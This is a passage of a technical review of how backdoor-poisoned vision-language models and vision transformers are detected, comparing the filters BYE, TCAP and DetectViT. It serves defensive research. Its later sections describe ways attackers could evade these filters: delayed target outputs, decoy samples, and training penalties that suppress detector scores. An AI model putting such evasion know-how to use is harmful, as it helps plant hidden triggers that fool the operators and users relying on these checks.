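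Low poisoning rates are the greater concern. The main experiments all used a rate of 10%, or roughly 620 to 1,000 poisoned samples per dataset. At 1%, ScienceQA would contain about 62 poisoned samples. The attention signal may well persist at that level. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* tests CleanSight, which looks for abnormal shifts of attention between image and text while a model is in use. CleanSight still detected 97% of triggered inputs when only 1% of the model's training data was poisoned. It measures a different property of attention from BYE, but the result suggests that a model can develop an abnormal response to the trigger from few poisoned samples.

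BYE, however, also has to find the poisoned samples without labels. The fitting procedure places the two curves wherever they best describe the whole dataset. If the entropies of about 6,150 clean samples have a long tail on one side, using the second curve for that tail may improve the fit more than using it for 62 poisoned samples. BYE would then discard part of the tail or, if the two curves overlapped too much in every layer, find no usable layer. Rong and colleagues expect a Gaussian mixture to handle low poisoning rates better than k-means because it models the spread of each group, but they compared the two at a poisoning rate of 10%.

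Filters that don't use attention can have the same difficulty. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, Li and colleagues' filter removed enough poisoned samples at a 20% poisoning rate to cut the attack success rate to 4%, but it missed the poison at all four rates they tried between 0 and 5%.

### What BYE would do to a clean dataset

A company that fine-tunes models for many customers will mostly receive clean datasets, so a filter's behaviour on them matters at least as much as its recall. Rong and colleagues report results only for poisoned datasets, so the following account of clean ones is inferred from the steps of the method.

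If the entropies in each layer form a single peak, the two fitted curves should overlap heavily and no layer should reach an index of 2.0. BYE would have no score to split, so it would make sense to keep all the data. In that case, the threshold would work as a test for poison, although its stated purpose is to choose layers.

The entropy distribution of clean data can also have two humps. A dataset might combine captions for photographs with questions about small print in scanned documents. Attention might spread over about 200 image tokens for the captions, with an entropy of 5.30, and over about 30 for the small print, with an entropy of 3.40. If both groups had a width of 0.5, the index would be 2.7, as high as for a real backdoor, and BYE would delete every question about small print. Once a single layer has qualified, the last step always removes a group, without checking whether it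 is poisoned.

When Li and colleagues ran their filter on clean data, it removed 5% to 10% of the samples if the data came from a single source and 20% if it came from several. Their scores do not use attention, so these percentages cannot be applied to BYE, but mixed data would plausibly be harder for BYE too.

The company can guard against this by reading some of the samples BYE removed. In the experiments with the black square, nearly all of those samples would have had the answer "Backdoor Attack!", whereas legitimate questions about small print would have many different answers. The check is less reliable if the attacker picks an inconspicuous target, such as always answering "B" to a multiple-choice question.

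## Filtering poisoned samples by attention allocation

BYE measures how attention spreads within the image, so it works poorly on triggers that cover the whole picture or sit in the text. Liu and colleagues designed TCAP (Tri-Component Attention Profiling) to filter training data in the same setting. It follows BYE's procedure, with two rounds of fine-tuning and no clean data, but measures how each head divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's text.

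### Attention allocation divergence

Liu and colleagues found that in models fine-tuned on poisoned data, a trigger changes how only a few heads allocate their attention, mainly in the deeper layers. They call this attention allocation divergence. Some of these heads shift attention from the system instructions to the image, and others do the reverse. When they plotted the share of attention going to the system instructions for one head of each kind, the clean samples formed a dense cluster and most of the poisoned ones lay well outside it.

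Liu and colleagues argue that heads that attend less to the system instructions let the model bypass the safety limits written there. In their account, heads that attend more to the instructions keep the output well formed, because the residual stream already contains the information about the trigger.

They tested neither idea, and the first fits their experiments poorly. The system prompts they list for their datasets contain no safety rules, only instructions about the answer, such as giving the letter of the correct option. The attacker's output was always "Backdoor Attack!", a harmless string that violates only the requested format.

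There are simpler explanations. A model about to produce a fixed sentence does not need an instruction about option letters, so a head that normally attends to that instruction may stop doing so. A head that normally searches the image may no longer have a target and may put its weight on an attention sink instead. The first token of the prompt is a common sink, and TCAP counts it as part of the system instructions. Because TCAP sums the attention on all system tokens, it cannot distinguish a head that attends to the instructions from one that attends to the sink.

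Which attacks we should expect TCAP to miss depends on what causes the shift. If the shift occurs because the model ignores the requested format, an attack whose target output follows that format, such as always answering "B", might cause a smaller shift.

### The system share as a reference

TCAP calculates all three shares for each head but uses only the system share to choose heads and identify poisoned samples. An attacker can alter the image or the question, but the system instructions and template markers are the same in every sample, so a change in the system share cannot come from a change in the system text.

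The rest of the input, such as a long question, can lower the system tokens' share of attention even without a trigger, because softmax divides every weight by a sum over all tokens. For example, if the system tokens total 6 before this division, the image tokens 10 and the user's text 4, their shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the question were twice as long and its tokens scored about the same, the text total would rise to about 8 and the system share would fall to about 0.25.

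Relying on one share also hides exchanges between the other two. Suppose the system share is 0.3 and a trigger raises the image share from 0.5 to 0.6 while lowering the user-text share from 0.2 to 0.1. The system share doesn't change. CleanSight, the run-time detector from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, leaves out the system tokens and divides each head's image share by its user-text share, so its ratio would rise from 2.5 to 6. But CleanSight would miss a shift away from the system instructions that raises the image and user-text shares by the same factor, which TCAP would register.

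### Choosing the heads

For each head, TCAP rescales the system shares of all samples to run from 0 to 1 and fits mixtures of one to five bell curves. It keeps the mixture with the lowest Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Each additional curve adds three parameters (a centre, a width and a weight), so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 3. For the 6,218 samples of ScienceQA, that is an average of only 0.0005 per sample, so a slightly lopsided distribution of clean samples could justify another curve.

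TCAP then divides the curves into a minority group, which it treats as potentially poisoned, and a background group. Its separation score measures how little the two overlap:

$$\mathrm{SS} = \frac{1}{\int \min\big(f_t(x),\, f_b(x)\big)\,dx + \epsilon}$$

Here *f*ₜ is the sum of the weighted curves in the minority group, *f*_b is the same sum for the background, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the curves fit well, the integral equals the lowest error rate achievable by sorting samples with this head alone. For two equally wide curves with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.070 and the score is about 14 when their centres are two widths apart. At four widths, the overlap is 0.012 and the score is about 82.

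Because each curve is weighted by its group's share of the samples, the overlap cannot exceed the smaller group's share. If a head separates 12 unusual samples from the rest of a set of 6,218, the overlap is at most 0.002 and the score is at least about 500, even if the separation is poor. The score is therefore biased towards small groups, while BYE's separation index is not.

TCAP ranks the heads in the last eight layers by this score and keeps the best ten. Each of these heads votes "poisoned" on any sample with more than a 0.01% chance of belonging to the head's minority group. This threshold is so low that a head would vote "poisoned" on about 40% of the clean samples if the two curves were four widths apart. At eight widths, the share would fall to about 0.1%. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.001% to 1%, F1 on SIG, the trigger made of faint stripes, stayed between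 87.8% and 89.7%. The selected heads must therefore separate most samples widely.

### Combining votes from unequal heads

Some of the ten heads are more reliable than others, but the company has no labels to identify them. TCAP uses Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating the error rates of observers who disagree. The method starts from a rough guess at which samples are poisoned, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps until the results converge.

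In one step, the method estimates each head's reliability from the current guess. If the guess contains 600 poisoned samples and a head voted "poisoned" on 570 of them, its hit rate is 95%. If it also voted "poisoned" on 56 of 5,600 supposedly clean samples, its false alarm rate is 1%. In the other step, the method uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each sample is poisoned:

$$p = \frac{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{poisoned})}{\pi \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{poisoned}) + (1-\pi) \prod_j P(v_j \mid \text{clean})}$$

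Here π is the estimated share of poisoned samples and *v*ⱼ is the vote of head *j*. TCAP removes every sample whose final probability is above 0.5.

Suppose that 10% of the samples are poisoned and three heads vote on one of them:

| Head | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Vote | Probability of this vote if poisoned ÷ if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | poisoned | 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 |
| B | 70% | 20% | clean | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
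| C | 60% | 30% | clean | 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.571 |

The three ratios multiply to 20.4. Before the vote, the odds that the sample was poisoned were 1 to 9, so they are now 20.4 to 9, a probability of 69%. TCAP removes the sample although two of the three heads voted "clean". If all three votes were reversed, the probability would be 4%, and TCAP would keep the sample despite a majority for "poisoned".

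The multiplication assumes that the heads make their mistakes independently. This is doubtful for heads in neighbouring layers, which read much of the same information from the residual stream. For example, a vote from a head with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% raises the probability that a sample is poisoned from 10% to 44%, which is not enough to remove it. If a second head merely repeats the first head's votes, the formula gives 84%, although the second vote adds no evidence. Because the method estimates reliability from agreement, it would also rate heads as reliable if they all reacted to the same unusual but harmless samples.

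### How much each step contributes

Liu and colleagues tested TCAP on InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, usually with 10% of the training samples poisoned. To measure each step's contribution, they removed the steps one at a time and ran the method against Blend, which mixes a faint second image into the picture. The table gives F1 on ScienceQA:

| Version | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
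|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.3% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Average over heads instead of head selection | 43.0% | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| Heads from all layers | 67.2% | 31.9% | 11.0% |
| Always two curves | 65.6% | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| Plain average of votes | 51.7% | 63.1% | 63.0% |

Every removal lowers performance by more than 30 points on every model. Head selection matters most for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5, as one would expect if only a few heads respond and some shift in opposite directions.

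Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Beyond Static Cues* with a different detector, EVO-Detect. When they limited it to attention at the first token, averaged over the last layer's heads, its F1 against a patch trigger was 0%.

The numbers of layers and heads matter too. These F1 scores appear to come from LLaVA-NeXT, since the results for Blend and SIG at the default settings match that model's main results exactly:

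| Setting | Patch | Blend | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 layers | 0.2% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Last 4 layers | 98.1% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Last 6 layers | 99.3% | 98.5% | 87.5% |
| **Last 8 layers, 10 heads (default)** | 99.3% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Last 10 layers | 99.3% | 98.5% | 86.1% |
| All layers | 99.2% | 89.9% | 13.7% |
| 4 heads | 85.3% | 81.4% | 1.4% |
| 6 heads | 93.2% | 92.2% | 1.4% |
| 8 heads | 99.3% | 98.6% | 62.1% |
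| 12 heads | 99.3% | 98.6% | 79.7% |
| 14 heads | 99.3% | 94.2% | 77.1% |

Most of these changes have little effect on filtering for patches and Blend, but they harm it for SIG. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure with six heads to poor coverage, since so few heads may not capture all the ways the model reacts to the stripes. The precision and recall behind the 1.4% suggest another cause. With six heads, TCAP removed about 230 samples, of which only about six were poisoned. The highest-ranked heads had apparently separated a group of unusual clean samples, which could happen with a score that favours small groups, and the useful heads were further down the ranking.

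The two tables differ in one result, the F1 for LLaVA-NeXT on Blend without the restriction to deep layers, which is 31.9% in one and 89.9% in the other. The restriction helps in both tables, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

CleanSight's results also weaken the case for using the last eight layers as a general rule. Its ratio best separated triggered from clean inputs in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, roughly 10 to 24 of 32. CleanSight measures a different shift in a different model, so both findings may be correct, but a defender with a new model could not assume that the last quarter of the layers are the right ones to examine.

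Filtering with a high F1 usually led to a clean model. After filtering and retraining, the Blend attack succeeded on at most 6.2% of triggered inputs in 14 of the 15 model-dataset combinations. The exception was Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, at 15.6%, where TCAP had missed about 43 poisoned samples, or about 0.8% of the remaining data. The retraining procedure may also have contributed, because the published algorithm starts the second fine-tuning from the model already trained on the poisoned data.

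### Lower poisoning rates

Liu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on ScienceQA with LLaVA-NeXT. For a patch, F1 stayed above 99% at every rate. SIG was harder:

| Poisoning rate | Precision on SIG | Recall on SIG | F1 on SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 15% | 99.8% | 92.7% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 82.2% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 81.8% |

Halving the poisoning rate from 10% to 5% left recall unchanged but reduced precision by more than 17 points. At 5%, TCAP removed 256 poisoned samples and about 59 clean ones, and missed about 55 poisoned samples. Liu and colleagues describe the false positives at this rate as minimal, which is fair as a share of the clean data (about 1%) but not as a share of the samples TCAP removed (about 19%).

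They report no results for poisoning rates below 5%. At 1%, TCAP would have the same difficulty as BYE in finding about 62 poisoned samples without labels. Heads that single out a similar number of unusual clean samples could also be among the ten selected, in place of heads that respond to the trigger.

### Targets, templates and settings

All of TCAP's experiments used the same target sentence, so every poisoned sample had the same answer, unrelated to the question. The experiments did not test TCAP on a target that resembles an ordinary answer.

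Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of TCAP on LLaVA-1.5 in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, using photo captions and a 5% poisoning rate. This version scored each layer without head selection or voting and used clean images for calibration. The AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 against four attacks that replace the whole answer with a fixed sentence. Two other attacks, VLOOD and TrojVLM, insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption. The AUC was 0.96 for VLOOD but only 0.69 for TrojVLM.

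TrojVLM trains the model to preserve the meaning of the original caption, so the model must keep using the image and the instructions in the usual way. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* suggests that this is why TrojVLM was also harder for CleanSight than other attacks. The good results on the other five attacks show that a simple allocation score can work without head selection if the defender has clean images for comparison. Much of TCAP's procedure may therefore substitute for clean data.

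TCAP also needs every sample to have the same system prompt, as in each dataset tested, for the system share to work as a reference. If a customer's data combines several tasks, each with its own instructions, the system shares could fall into separate groups even when no sample is poisoned.

Liu and colleagues found in labelled tests of three known attacks that eight layers, ten heads and a 0.01% threshold worked best. A company facing an unknown trigger would have no labels, so it could not discover that eight heads were too few. However, the same settings also worked on four other datasets and two other models when the trigger was Blend.

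### A weaker result from another group

Huang and colleagues compared EVO-Detect with several methods, including TCAP, and got much worse results for TCAP than its original paper reported. On ScienceQA with Blend, the attack still succeeded after TCAP's filtering 41.1% of the time on InternVL2.5, compared with 0.15% in the original paper, and 56.7% of the time on Qwen3-VL, compared with 15.6%. Accuracy on clean questions fell to 67% and 60% respectively, which suggests that TCAP removed many good samples. Averaged over two models, four datasets and all their triggers, including text and combined image-text triggers, 44.4% of attacks still succeeded.

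The attacks or the training may have differed. Before any filtering, their models answered 88% to 90% of clean questions correctly, compared with about 97% for the same two models in the original paper. BYE also did badly in their tests. Against a patch on InternVL2.5, it left an attack success rate of 83.5%, while Rong and colleagues reported 9.0%. Liu and colleagues also found that BYE detected nearly all such samples. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from the setup rather than TCAP. But TCAP loses over 30 points when any one step changes, so it could easily perform worse under different training conditions.

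### Clean datasets and informed attackers

Liu and colleagues did not test TCAP on a dataset without poison. *GradSentry* (2026) reports such a test for a language-model filter based on training gradients, which kept an average of 97.17% of clean samples across four datasets. TCAP might do worse because it has no minimum separation score. BYE stops if no layer reaches its threshold, but TCAP always uses the ten best heads, however low their scores, and would remove any clean samples on which those heads agreed.

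The TCAP paper also doesn't test the method against an attacker who knows how it works. The closest evidence comes from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, which tests CleanSight against attackers who added penalties to the training objective so that triggered inputs would have normal attention ratios or normal anomaly scores. CleanSight still detected at least 92% of the triggered inputs, and in some cases the penalties weakened the backdoor itself. These attackers are stronger than the one TCAP assumes, who only uploads data to a fine-tuning service and can't add such penalties. But the result does not directly apply to TCAP, because CleanSight uses clean images and a different measure. Li and colleagues also tested their filter, which does not use attention, against attackers with full knowledge of it, and some attacks escaped detection.

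An attacker who can only upload data might still evade TCAP by delaying the target, so that the answer begins normally and the attacker's text appears several tokens later. TCAP measures attention only at the first token, where the model might still behave as usual. Huang and colleagues tried delayed targets against EVO-Detect, which normally follows the first five tokens. With a trigger that combined image and text and a delay of seven tokens, 43.3% of attacks succeeded after filtering. Extending the window to 12 tokens reduced this to 3.3%.

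The attacker could also create decoys by giving a small set of samples a different, harmless pattern and an unusual fixed answer. If the decoys produced a clearer separation than the real trigger, they could take most of the ten places, and TCAP would remove them but leave the poisoned samples in the data.

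## Comparing attention heads with each other in vision transformers

BYE and TCAP need a whole training set, which an operator checking single images at run time does not have. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for training data by comparing the model's attention heads with each other. The detector works on vision transformers that have a CLS token, including the image encoders of some multimodal models.

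An earlier defence also worked on single images. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) mapped the image regions that most influenced a model's decision. The maps highlighted the trigger patch in backdoored vision transformers, but were much worse at locating it in convolutional networks. Covering the highlighted region of a test image greatly reduced the attack success rate. This defence only helps if the trigger is confined to part of the image, but DetectViT has a separate score for triggers that cover the whole image.

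### The similarity score

DetectViT takes the CLS token's attention row from every head in every layer. It drops the weight that the CLS token gives itself and renormalises the rest, which leaves a distribution *p* over the image patches for each head. With *n* heads in a layer, the similarity score is

$$S_{\mathrm{cons}} = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{h<h'} \frac{p^{(\ell,h)} \cdot p^{(\ell,h')}}{\lVert p^{(\ell,h)}\rVert\, \lVert p^{(\ell,h')}\rVert}$$

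The fraction inside the sum is the cosine similarity of heads *h* and *h*′ in layer ℓ. It is 1 if the two heads divide their attention identically and 0 if they attend to no patch in common. DetectViT averages this similarity over all pairs of heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average.

The score is meant to catch what Huang and colleagues call complete attention hijacking, in which a conspicuous patch draws the attention of nearly all the heads to the same place. Large weights dominate cosine similarity, so heads can be very similar even when the patch receives only part of their attention. For example, two heads that each spread their attention evenly over 50 patches, with no patches in common, have a similarity of 0. If a trigger patch takes 20% of each head's attention, the similarity rises to 0.76, and at 50% it reaches 0.98.

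But comparing heads works only if most of them converge on the trigger. A layer with 12 heads has 66 pairs, and if six heads converge, only 15 of those pairs become similar.

### The entropy variance score

A faint pattern over the whole image affects the heads unevenly. In the example that Huang and colleagues illustrate, some heads spread their attention over nearly all the patches while others narrow it to a few. They call this partial attention hijacking and measure it by the variance of entropy across the heads of a layer:

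$$S_{\mathrm{var}} = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{h=1}^{n} \left( H\big(p^{(\ell,h)}\big) - \bar{H}^{(\ell)} \right)^2$$

Here *H* is Shannon entropy and *H̄* is its average over the layer's heads.

Suppose that a layer has 16 heads, and that on a clean image eight have an entropy of 5.5 and eight have an entropy of 3.5. The average is 4.5 and the variance is 1. If a trigger changes these entropies to 6.0 and 3.0, the variance rises to 2.25 but the average stays at 4.5, so a detector that looked for low average entropy would miss the change. These variances are close to the averages in the experiments on LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, where the variance peaked at 1.04 for clean images and 2.26 for triggered ones.

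When the score is the maximum similarity over all layers, the operator does not need to know which layers a trigger affects. However, the maximum can hide a change. If the similarity in one layer is always about 0.84, a trigger that raises the similarity in another layer from 0.3 to 0.7 does not change the score.

To set the thresholds, DetectViT calculates both scores on a small set of clean images, usually 64 or 128, which can come from any public dataset. Each threshold is the mean of these scores plus three standard deviations:

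$$\tau = \mu + 3\sigma$$

The detector flags an image if either score is above its threshold.

### Four attacks

Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT mainly on four attacks, with triggers in 5% of the test images.

*You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces BadViT, an attack whose trigger fills exactly one image patch. The attacker optimises the trigger's pixels to draw as much attention as possible in every layer. In *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022), the attacker puts several small triggers on the patches that matter most for the attack, and optimises them both to draw attention and to produce the target class. The attacker then changes a few of the model's parameters in the last attention layer and the classification layer.

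Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They optimised a patch so that CLIP would represent any picture containing it much like a picture of a banana. In the DetectViT experiments, this trigger covers exactly one of the model's 49 image patches. Liu and Zhang (2025) introduced BadVision in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. It backdoors only the image encoder of a multimodal model. Its trigger is faint noise over the whole picture, and in the original attack this noise changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In the DetectViT test, the noise made LLaVA-1.5 describe an aeroplane.

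The table gives the share of triggered images that each score detected, followed by the false positive rate:

| Attack | Model | Similarity alone | Entropy variance alone | Either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | 100% / 0.54% | 80.35% / 1.06% | 100% / 1.58% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | 90.40% / 4.22% | 44.20% / 1.76% | 90.80% / 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 100% / 0.02% | 89.52% / 0.16% | 100% / 0.17% |
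| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's encoder | 0% / 0% | 96.00% / 3.00% | 96.00% / 3.00% |

DetectViT's AUC was at least 0.95 on all four main attacks and at least 0.97 on five others. The five competing detectors all had false positive rates of at least 9.7% on each main attack. BackdoorIDS, which examines the encoder's output instead of its attention, matched DetectViT's 96% detection rate on BadVision but detected only 5% of the TrojViT images. It processes many partly masked copies of each image, so it took 3.3 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5's encoder. DetectViT, which uses attention weights that the model already computes, took 0.02 seconds.

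BadVision is the reason for having two scores. Similarity alone flagged none of its triggered images, while entropy variance flagged 96 out of 100. With only 100 triggered images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. For the patch triggers, entropy variance adds little except false alarms. On TrojViT, adding it flagged two more of the 500 triggered images, but also about 160 more clean ones.

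BadCLIP is the most persuasive of the patch results because heads converged on its trigger even though the trigger was not optimised to attract attention. BadViT and TrojViT optimised their triggers to do so, so it is unsurprising that a detector finds heads converging on them.

TrojViT may be harder to detect this way because it uses several patches, and two heads that both attend to the trigger can overlap very little if they attend to different patches. The attack also shows that an alarm does not prove the model has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe TrojViT as leaving the encoder unchanged. If so, the trigger draws attention by itself, and the same image would probably set off the alarm on a clean model. This matters little to an operator who only wants to reject bad images, but someone vetting a model could wrongly conclude that it has a backdoor.

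### Agreement between heads on clean images

DetectViT assumes that on clean images the heads of a layer attend to different regions and concentrate their attention to a similar degree. The measurements only partly support this, because the heads were already very similar on clean images. In the layer where similarity peaked, its average was 0.84 on clean images and 1.00 on triggered images in the BadViT model, 0.88 and 1.00 in the BadCLIP model, and 0.93 and 0.98 in the TrojViT model. The gap was smallest for TrojViT, which also had the most false alarms.

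Attention concentration also varies between clean heads. A layer would have a variance of 1.04 if the effective number of patches attended to by half its heads were nearly eight times that of the other half. DetectViT works because triggers raise these values further.

Attention sinks probably explain some of the agreement between heads. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, studied clean models, including an open version of CLIP, in which a few patches, mostly plain background, draw much of the CLS token's attention. In the CLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer were consistently very active at these patches, just before the heavy attention appeared. Jiang and colleagues could move the sinks to any patch, or to an extra token outside the image, by changing where such neurons were active.

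If many heads attend to the same patch of sky, their similarity is high even without a trigger. Moving these attention sinks to an extra token would remove them from the weights that DetectViT compares, which might lower the scores of clean images and widen the gap between clean and triggered images. Neither paper tests this combination, which would also require new thresholds because the change affects every image.

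### False alarms and the choice of calibration images

If clean scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of them would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. With two scores, the false positive rate should then be at most 0.27%. Only the BadCLIP result is that low. The other three are between 1.58% and 5.94%.

Most of the excess probably comes from differences between the calibration images and the test images. The default calibration set was 128 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of plants and animals, while the test sets contained all sorts of objects and scenes. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven calibration sources and two sample sizes, which gives 14 results for each attack:

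| Attack | Triggered images detected | Lowest false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.58% | 10.37% |
| TrojViT | 88.6–94.6% | 3.66% | 20.33% |
| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.17% | 9.20% |
| BadVision | 91–98% | 0.16% | 9.15% |

The source of the calibration images affects the false alarm rate but has little effect on detection. The 0.17% false alarm rate for BadCLIP is the lowest of its 14 results, and the median is 6.6%. Calibrating on the same number of food pictures gave 8.52%. An operator could avoid much of this increase by calibrating on images from its own traffic, if it could be confident they were clean.

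### How many alarms are real

Even 0.17% is a high false positive rate if triggers are rare. When a share π of all images carries a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \pi + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that one image in 10,000 carries the BadCLIP trigger. A million images then include 100 triggered ones, and DetectViT flags them all. It also flags 0.17% of the 999,900 clean images, which is about 1,700. Only 100 of the 1,800 alarms are real, or about 6%. In the experiment, where one image in 20 carried the trigger, the same detector's alarms were real 97% of the time.

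At the median false positive rate of 6.6%, a million images would produce about 66,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 660 would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%. A sample of 128 clean images is too small to set a threshold that strict, because scores that occur once in 10,000 images are unlikely to appear in it. The operator would need tens of thousands of clean images, or would have to assume that the bell curve still fits the scores far out in its tail.

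Using the similarity score alone would help against BadCLIP. The score's false positive rate is 0.02%, or about 200 false alarms per million images, so a third of all alarms would be real, but the operator would have no protection against BadVision. The operator could instead pass the flagged images to a slower detector such as BackdoorIDS, which detected 93% of triggered images on BadCLIP with a false positive rate of 17%. If its errors were independent of DetectViT's, BackdoorIDS would confirm about 93 of the real alarms and 290 of the false ones, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real.

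Whether 6% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A service that asks the user for another picture could tolerate 1,700 false alarms in a million, but a service that needs a person to investigate each one probably could not.

### Attackers who train against the scores

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about DetectViT and penalise its scores while training the backdoor. The last column gives accuracy on clean images or, for BadVision, a caption-quality score.

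| Attack | Score penalised | Triggered images detected | Attack success rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | none | 100% | 100% | 83.0 |
| | similarity | 100% | 99.8% | 81.7 |
| | both | 100% | 100% | 40.7 |
| BadCLIP | none | 100% | 99.99% | 61.4 |
| | similarity | 100% | 99.96% | 61.1 |
| | both | 0.3% | 14.9% | 61.4 |
| BadVision | none | 96% | 99% | 85.4 |
| | entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 85.2 |
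| | both | 0% | 11% | 83.0 |

For TrojViT, all the figures stayed the same whichever score the attacker penalised. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged encoder, so these runs provide little evidence about an attack that actually adapts.

They conclude that the two scores are "unavoidable fingerprints of ViT backdoors", which an attacker cannot suppress without destroying the attack. The patch results give this some support. When the attacker penalised similarity alone, the heads' entropies became more uneven and the other score detected every triggered image. Penalising both scores halved BadViT's accuracy on clean images, which anyone testing the model would notice, and DetectViT still detected the attack.

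The BadVision results contradict the claim. With a penalty on entropy variance, the attack succeeded on 35% of triggered images, DetectViT flagged none of them, and the captions for clean images were about as good as before. The attack was much weaker than the original, but it still worked. An attacker who can submit several images needs only one to succeed, and three independent attempts at 35% each would produce at least one success 73% of the time. In a test with 1,000 classes, BadCLIP also kept a success rate of 14.9% while going almost undetected.

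The 35% success rate appears to come from only 100 images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 45%. The backdoor may also not have caused all of the successes. Liu and Zhang found that optimised noise of the same strength produced the attacker's caption for 21% of photographs even when the encoder was clean. Their target image was different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the penalty may have removed most of the backdoor and left noise that misleads the encoder by itself. In that case, the operator would still get wrong captions without any alarm.

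Yuan and colleagues had earlier found that a white square lying across the borders of several patches, or a faint picture blended into the whole image, barely changed the attention maps of DeiT-T. Backdoors with these triggers still reached success rates above 91%. The maps were averaged over all layers, however, so they could have hidden changes in individual heads of the kind DetectViT measures.

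## How the form of the trigger decides which measure works

A small patch occupies only a few image tokens, and attention can concentrate on them. This can lower the entropy of attention over the image, make heads converge on the same place, and shift attention between parts of the input. Many other triggers don't occupy a small region of the image. A faint pattern covers every image token, a greeting appears in the user's question, and a sentence structure or writing style isn't tied to any single token.

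### Patterns over the whole image

Liu and colleagues use their upper limit on the raw entropy of an attention row to explain why BYE should miss whole-image triggers. If the image receives a share *m* of the row, the limit is low for a patch on *s* tokens and much higher for a trigger that covers all *T* image tokens:

$$H_{\text{patch}} \le m \ln\frac{s}{m} \qquad\qquad H_{\text{whole}} \le m \ln\frac{T}{m}$$

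The argument assumes that the model uses its image attention only to extract the trigger, and that recognising a whole-image pattern takes attention to the whole image. The second assumption is doubtful because the stripes of SIG repeat across the image, so a few patches might be enough to recognise them. Attention could then collapse as it does for a patch trigger. The second limit holds for every image, with or without a trigger, so it shows only that a whole-image trigger doesn't force the entropy down.

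Liu and colleagues tested both filters on ScienceQA with 10% of the samples poisoned. The table gives F1 in per cent:

| Trigger | InternVL2.5: BYE | InternVL2.5: TCAP | LLaVA-NeXT: BYE | LLaVA-NeXT: TCAP | Qwen3-VL: BYE | Qwen3-VL: TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (faint second image) | 0.0 | 98.3 | 2.8 | 98.9 | 15.9 | 95.0 |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 9.9 | 92.1 | 7.7 | 89.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 |
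| WaNet (slight bending) | 4.0 | 99.2 | 8.4 | 81.6 | 16.6 | 93.4 |
| FTrojan (frequency changes) | 9.6 | 85.2 | 9.2 | 88.2 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

This comparison comes from the TCAP paper, which aimed to improve on BYE. The InternVL2.5 results are still good evidence, because BYE found nearly all the patches on that model, and its F1 fell from 98% to below 10% when only the trigger changed. The results on the other two models are weaker evidence about the form of the trigger, since BYE did badly there even with patches. Rong and colleagues had tested BYE only on various kinds of patches.

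TCAP's errors differ from trigger to trigger. On SIG it removed very few clean samples but missed 15% to 22% of the poisoned ones. On FTrojan it also missed poisoned samples, and about one in ten of the samples it removed was clean. Its lowest recall was 70%, for WaNet on LLaVA-NeXT, which left about 185 poisoned samples in the data, a poisoning rate of 3.2%. That could be enough to keep the backdoor working. Liu and colleagues report the attack success rate after retraining only for Blend, and give just detection scores for the other three triggers.

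### When entropy rises instead of falling

BYE removes the group of samples with lower entropy, so if a trigger raises the entropy, BYE removes the clean samples. Suppose a tenth of the data is poisoned, and entropy centres on 5.2 for the clean samples and 6.0 for the poisoned ones, both with a width of 0.25. The separation index is 2.3, so the layer passes BYE's threshold of 2.0, and BYE discards the clean samples and keeps the poisoned ones.

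Almost the same thing happened with Blend on LLaVA-NeXT. BYE's precision was 1.57% and its recall 14.31%, so it removed about 5,670 of the 6,218 samples but only about 90 of the 620 poisoned ones. Nearly all of the roughly 550 samples it kept carried the trigger. The model retrained on them answered no clean question correctly and gave the attacker's sentence for every triggered one.

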